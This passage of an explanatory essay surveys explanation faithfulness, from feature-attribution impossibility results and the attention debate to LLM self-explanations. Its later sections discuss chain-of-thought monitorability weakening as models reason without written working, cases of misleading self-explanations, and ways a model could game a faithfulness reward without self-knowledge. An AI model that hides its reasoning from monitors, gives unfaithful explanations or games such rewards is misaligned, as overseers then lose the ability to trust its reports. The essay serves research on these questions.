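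### What a feature's score leaves open

Feature attribution scores can also be misleading when the model wasn't designed to deceive. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and which treat each feature separately when the model does.

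For example, a loan model might use only income and give an applicant a score of 0.6, when the average over all applicants is 0.4. If the features' contributions must add up to the difference, income gets +0.2. The applicant may conclude that a higher income would help. But as long as the average remains 0.4, the explanation is +0.2 whether the model's score rises, falls or stays level just above the applicant's income.

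Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this argument. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, they construct two models that behave in those ways but receive the same score for the feature. To do this, they adjust each model far from the input, where a flexible network can take almost any values. Someone who relies on the score alone cannot tell the two models apart, and so cannot be sure of doing better than guessing. Nevertheless, the paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

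The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of several datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could predict if raising a feature slightly would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images none of the methods clearly beat guessing.

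This does not by itself favour built-in explanations. To find the correct answers, Bilodeau and colleagues ran each network on 20 copies of an example with one feature slightly changed. That procedure is also post-hoc and black-box, and it works because it tests the exact question asked. Readers can make the same mistake with built-in scores. SENN's explanations were more stable than those of LIME and SHAP, but a coefficient in a model of its form can still be half the true slope, for example when f(x) = x².

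Correlated features cause a different problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for whole groups can avoid this failure, and builds such groups into a neural network. SOCRAT's groups of words have a similar advantage when two words always appear together.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose that age and years of work experience predict a salary equally well. One trained model may rely on age and another on experience. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change when the developer retrains it, and a stable ranking will be wrong about at least one of them. The paper's analysis includes the lasso, a linear method that tends to keep only a few features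 and is considered interpretable by many people. Its weights correctly describe each trained model, but they can credit only one of two nearly interchangeable features. Averaging feature scores across many models makes the scores more stable, but they no longer separate the features within a correlated group.

### What does a built-in weight prove?

Attention weights are a useful test case because the network uses them to compute its prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that this is not enough to make them an explanation. They measured how well the ranking of words by attention matched their ranking by gradients, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was about 0.37 for a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately before combining them.

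They also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the network's attention fell mainly on "waste". With new weights that emphasised "was", the network still gave a 1% chance that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by only 0.006.

A recurrent network makes this possible by spreading information between words. Suppose that after the network processes the review, the vector at each position would by itself produce a score between −4.5 and −4.7. Any weighted average of those scores is also in that range, which corresponds to a probability of about 1%. The network uses the weights in its calculation, but they barely affect the result.

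Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each review, while a real network learns to produce its weights together with everything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another set of weights does not make the original set wrong, because attention provides *an* explanation, not the only one.

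The first check was whether the tasks needed attention at all. When every word got equal weight, a news classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing its attention weights could reveal little. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. If the original weights identify important words, they should help this network too. For comparison, the researchers trained a recurrent network to make nearly the same predictions as the original but with very different attention weights. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

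| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Deliberately different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most helpful on three of the four tasks and nearly tied for first on anaemia, so they are not arbitrary. But weights can help a second network without describing how the first one reached its answer, just as a person's highlights could. The simple network also trained with these weights, so it might have learned a code from their pattern, which is a risk in any test that involves retraining.

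Later work has added evidence for both sides. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training alternative attention failed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The weights may therefore be easy to replace partly because the task is simple classification. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) finds that attention matches the importance of the network's internal vectors better than that of the input words. One would expect this if the vectors mix information from several words.

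Attention can also be nearly the same whether a model follows an instruction or breaks it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests a language model told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. Attention on the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, not a direct measure of what information the model uses.

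A built-in weight is therefore evidence only about the calculation in which it appears. An attention weight describes how much of a vector entered a sum, but not which words shaped that vector. Concept scores have the same problem when leakage gives them extra information. The four researchers in the attention dispute later wrote the FRESH paper together, and its guarantee does not depend on whether attention weights are faithful.

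### Existing models and lost accuracy

The main practical argument for post-hoc methods is that many models are already in use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who designed SENN, concede that post-hoc explanations may be the only option for a trained model. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a method that works on any model lets people compare different models in the same way. Even Rudin allows that post-hoc explanations can expose faults. She describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, a label for the type of equipment. She writes that either a built-in or a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

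Interpretable models also take more work to build. Rudin notes that they require expert knowledge and that finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, though CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute. A company may not want to replace a secret model it can charge for with three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker alternative would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

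The effect of built-in explanations on accuracy varies. Lyu and colleagues cite studies of language tasks in which more interpretable models did worse, and others in which explanations improved performance, especially with little training data. The 2026 results for built-in designs are also mixed. Dai and Goebel's extractor lost almost no accuracy on film reviews but nearly 12 percentage points on images, while the concept layer of Madsen and colleagues reduced their language models' performance only slightly.

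These results fit Rudin's claim better than they may seem to, because she makes it mainly for data with a small number of meaningful features. Loan and bail decisions often use such data, so there is a strong case for trying a fully readable model first. For text and images, a built-in design offers a definite but narrow guarantee, and a developer has to decide whether it justifies replacing the model.

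### One selector, two uses

The two approaches overlap. For example, a developer could take an existing model that rates beer reviews and train a selector to find a few words that produce nearly the same rating as the full review. The model still receives every word when it makes its actual prediction, so the highlighted words are a post-hoc explanation. FOCI, the 2026 method for tissue images, uses a selector in this way.

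The developer could instead send the selected words to a new predictor and publish that predictor's rating, which makes the same selector part of a self-explaining model. Both systems might highlight "lovely amber colour", but only the second guarantees that the predictor did not receive the rest of the review. However, the second system cannot explain ratings that the old model has already given.

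The developer could also train the new pair to imitate the old model's ratings. Ji and colleagues describe using self-explaining networks this way. Such networks can imitate a complex model more closely than a small decision tree can. The pair's rationales then show which words its own predictor received, but they are only indirect evidence about the old model, which may reach the same ratings from different words.

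Some built-in and post-hoc methods use the same mathematics. Ji and colleagues point out that SHAP calculates Shapley values for a finished model, while the network SASANet is designed to use them in making its predictions. Each approach can also help test the other. Camburu checked three post-hoc methods on sentiment analysis using a model that is expected to reveal which words it relies on. Researchers can also use post-hoc methods to examine the parts of a self-explaining model that its explanation leaves out, such as the network that computes its concepts.

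## When a language model explains its own answer, is the explanation faithful?

A chatbot will usually give reasons for its answer if a user asks, and this requires no selector, labelled concepts or thousands of altered inputs. Researchers call these reasons *self-explanations*, but a model that writes them is not a self-explaining model in the strict sense, because nothing in its design makes the answer depend on the reasons.

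Suppose a model rates a beer review and replies, "Five stars, because the reviewer admires the ruby colour." The colour may have led to the rating, or the model may have relied instead on the praise of the aroma or the name of a popular brewery. The reply would sound equally convincing in each case.

### Reasons before and after the answer

In the reply above, the rating comes first, so the stated reason cannot have influenced it, though it may still correctly describe what did. If the model instead writes, "The reviewer admires the ruby colour, so five stars", the rating can depend on the reason. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called *chain of thought*. Even with chain of thought, the rating can depend on the review alone and not on the written reasoning.

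*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* if it reflects how the model reached its decision, and *causal faithfulness* if the decision depends on the written explanation. Reasons written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness. Researchers test causal faithfulness by deleting steps from the written reasoning or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need those steps. If it changes, the steps mattered, but the model may also have relied on something it did not write down.

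By the end of 2026, models could do much more without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of its tests, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), links this ability to better pretraining and expects written reasoning to become a weaker basis for monitoring. Training may counteract the trend, since Bakker and Anwar report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that monitoring improved after they rewarded models for reasoning that is informative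 about their output.

### Predicting the answers to related questions

Many earlier tests planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the model admitted using it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that such tests stop working as models become harder to mislead. Its own test, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer to predict the model's other answers, has five steps:

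1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same dataset, usually about a person whose record differs in at most two features.
3. A second language model, the observer, receives both questions and the first model's answer to the original one. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question.
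4. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers check both predictions.

Suppose the model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. An explanation that emphasised age would have helped the observer predict the change in diagnosis, while one that mentioned only chest pain would not.

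The score compares the observer's accuracy in the two conditions:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the errors. If accuracy instead falls to 61% with explanations, errors increase by 30% and the score is −30%.

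The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Newer models have since surpassed them. Six of the seven datasets concerned heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee turnover, income, and responses to bank marketing. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, and the results are averages over five observers. In the table, an explanation counts as highly misleading if all five observers predicted the wrong answer after receiving it.

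| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Score | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest, so size seems to matter little once a model is past a modest level of ability. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading. This figure may overstate the harm, because the definition does not require observers to have been right without the explanation, and some answers may have been hard to predict either way.

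Other explanations are plainly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the vehicle continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it made the vehicle swerve into the men.

The dilemmas had the lowest average score of any dataset, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. All the Gemma 3 models had negative scores on them, including −30.4% for the 12B version. Elsewhere, there was little sign that models hide their use of sensitive characteristics. In the income data, highly misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that most failures reflect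 the difficulty of explaining how the relevant features were used, not an attempt to hide bias.

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also gave observers the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. The chain of thought helped observers less, perhaps because it was longer, averaging 722 words compared with 135 for the explanation.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

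Any sensible account of the question might help the observer, so a gain in accuracy does not prove that a model described its own reasoning. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the scores for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
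| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was consistently better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But explanations from other models achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit does not depend on such knowledge.

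The remaining advantage of a model's own explanation might not require the explanation to report how the model reached its answer either. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted the answer correctly from the model's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's. GPT-5.2 may simply associate a short time at a company with leaving, and that association could shape both its explanation and its next answer.

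Part of the gain also comes from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes in a model's answer. When the answer stayed the same, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. The two observers that were most accurate without explanations gained only about 5 percentage points from them, while the other three gained 11 to 12. The researchers count this correction as a benefit of the explanations. However, a confident defence of the first answer might lead an observer to predict the same answer again, whatever reasons the defence contains. This would also help explain why borrowed explanations worked so well.

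### The case against self-explanations

Five months later, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that self-explanations are highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They give three reasons.

When a transformer generates a word, it can use the internal vectors it computed for earlier words, so some information about how it reached an answer may still be available when it explains that answer. Their argument that language models have no access to this process, because they generate explanations in the same way as any other text, therefore goes too far. However, a model may not use that information in its explanation, and ordinary training does not directly reward it for doing so. The small advantage of a model's own explanations is consistent with limited access but does not prove it.

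They also argue that an explanation is faithful only if the decision is separate from it, whereas asking a model for reasons can change its answer. This matters to anyone who wants to know how the model answers when nobody asks for reasons. But faithfulness does not always require separation. Rationale and concept models deliberately make the explanation part of the decision, and their guarantees come from this design.

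Herrewijnen and colleagues' third reason is that models can produce coherent justifications for answers that result from bias, invention or a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.2's answers to the dilemma fit this description. They also cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. This is a strong reason not to rely on any single explanation, because readers cannot detect the problem from the text. Explanations could still be informative on average.

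The objections to existing tests concern variation between runs, sensitivity to wording and the deletion of words. They apply only partly to tests in which an observer predicts related answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the variation between runs by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. An observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer would score 77.8%, while observers given its explanations scored 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

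The researchers tested whether wording affected the score by giving Qwen3-32B three versions of their instructions. The score stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%, within the margin of error. Individual answers may still have changed even though the average was stable.

The objection to deleting words does not apply, because both questions come from real records and have no gaps. This approach needs suitable data, however. To test questions about social stereotypes, the researchers had a language model write the altered versions, and the scores were 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The subject may explain these low scores, as with the moral dilemmas, but the artificial questions may also explain them. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that synthetic text can contain patterns that models exploit.

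Herrewijnen and colleagues set this kind of test aside in a footnote because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. For example, a model could give a doctor arguments for and against each possible diagnosis. The doctor could check these against the patient's record, so they would be useful even if they did not describe the model's reasoning. But advising a rejected loan applicant to raise their income is useful only if the model used income. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal does not remove the need to measure faithfulness.

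The explanations usually helped people predict how the tested models would answer similar questions, but this does not show that the stated reasons produced a particular answer. An explanation might name chest pain when the model relied on a feature that usually accompanies it, and people could still predict its answers well. The main experiments used questions with two possible answers and gave the models no clear incentive to mislead. The researchers leave open whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasoning.

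### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

If self-explanations are only partly faithful, training might improve them. There are no correct explanations to use as training examples, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the particular model makes its decisions. Cheah and colleagues therefore derive the reward from the model's own behaviour.

They illustrate the idea with a question about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model has to choose whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose it chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The added word changed the decision, so a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward for each explanation is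 as follows:

| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changed | 1 | 0 |
| The decision stayed the same | 0 | 1 |

For each altered question, the model receives its own answer and writes 16 explanations of it. Training then makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely. The added text mattered in half of the training examples, so a model that always mentioned it, or never did, would average a reward of only 0.5.

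The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with two kinds of change: a single random word, such as "secretly", and a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C." They measured the correlation between whether a change mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. They tested each model on new questions from the two training datasets and on two others.

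| Type of change | Model | Training datasets: before → after | New datasets: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Llama | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Hint | Qwen | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Random word | Llama | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

On familiar datasets, the training worked for both hints and random words. On new datasets, the figures support consistent transfer only for hints. Both models ended close to zero with random words, although Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent.

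Training on one kind of change helped little with the other. Training on random words raised Llama's score on hints only from 0.038 to 0.057. The paper's text gives the score after training as 0.178 and presents it as a sign that the model had learned a general rule, but in the paper's detailed results, 0.178 is the score for the reverse case, in which Llama trained on hints and was tested on random words. Qwen did not improve on random words after training on hints.

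### Earning the reward without self-knowledge

A model could earn much of the reward for hints by mentioning the hint whenever its answer matches it. The hints always favour a wrong answer that the model would often not have chosen otherwise, so when its answer matches the hint, the hint probably changed the decision. Anyone with the question and the answer could apply this rule without knowing anything about the model's reasoning.

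In a made-up example, the hint changes the model's decision on 50 of 100 questions, and on 45 of those the model adopts the suggested answer. On 5 of the other 50, it gives the suggested answer but would have done so without the hint. A model following the rule would then earn the reward in 90 of 100 cases and have a correlation of 0.8, higher than any result in the table. The rule would work equally well on new datasets, which may partly explain why the training on hints carried over. Llama's score of 0.25 suggests that it did not follow the rule reliably there.

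A random word does not favour any answer, so a model cannot use this shortcut. But it could still learn which sorts of added words usually matter in a familiar dataset. That knowledge might be useless on new datasets, which would fit the low scores there.

The reward is also easier to earn because a program checks only whether the explanation contains the added word or a variant of it, not whether the explanation gives the word as a reason. In one example, adding "tutorially" to one of the options changed the model's answer. The trained model's explanation used the word only while paraphrasing the option it had rejected, and did not indicate that the word had affected the decision, but it earned the full reward. The program can also miss an explanation that refers to the change in different words.

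Cheah and colleagues looked for two other ways of gaming the reward. They found no significant increase in copying from the question, but the explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the change. The researchers also acknowledge that the training data records which changes affected the original model. Training may change the model's decisions, and the reward may then favour explanations of decisions it would no longer make. They did not measure how far this happened.

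A separate experiment suggests that recognising an influence and reporting it are different skills. The researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a change had affected their decision. The models became better at this on familiar data, but they often still failed to mention the influence when they explained their answers.

Researchers could also use borrowed explanations here to help separate self-knowledge from a learned rule. They could give a different model the same question, hint and answer, and ask it whether the hint had affected the answer. If the second model did as well as the trained one, the training would not have required self-knowledge. The test would be most revealing when the trained model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. A model with self-knowledge would then leave the hint out of its explanation, while one that had only learned to mention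 hints matching its answer would include it.
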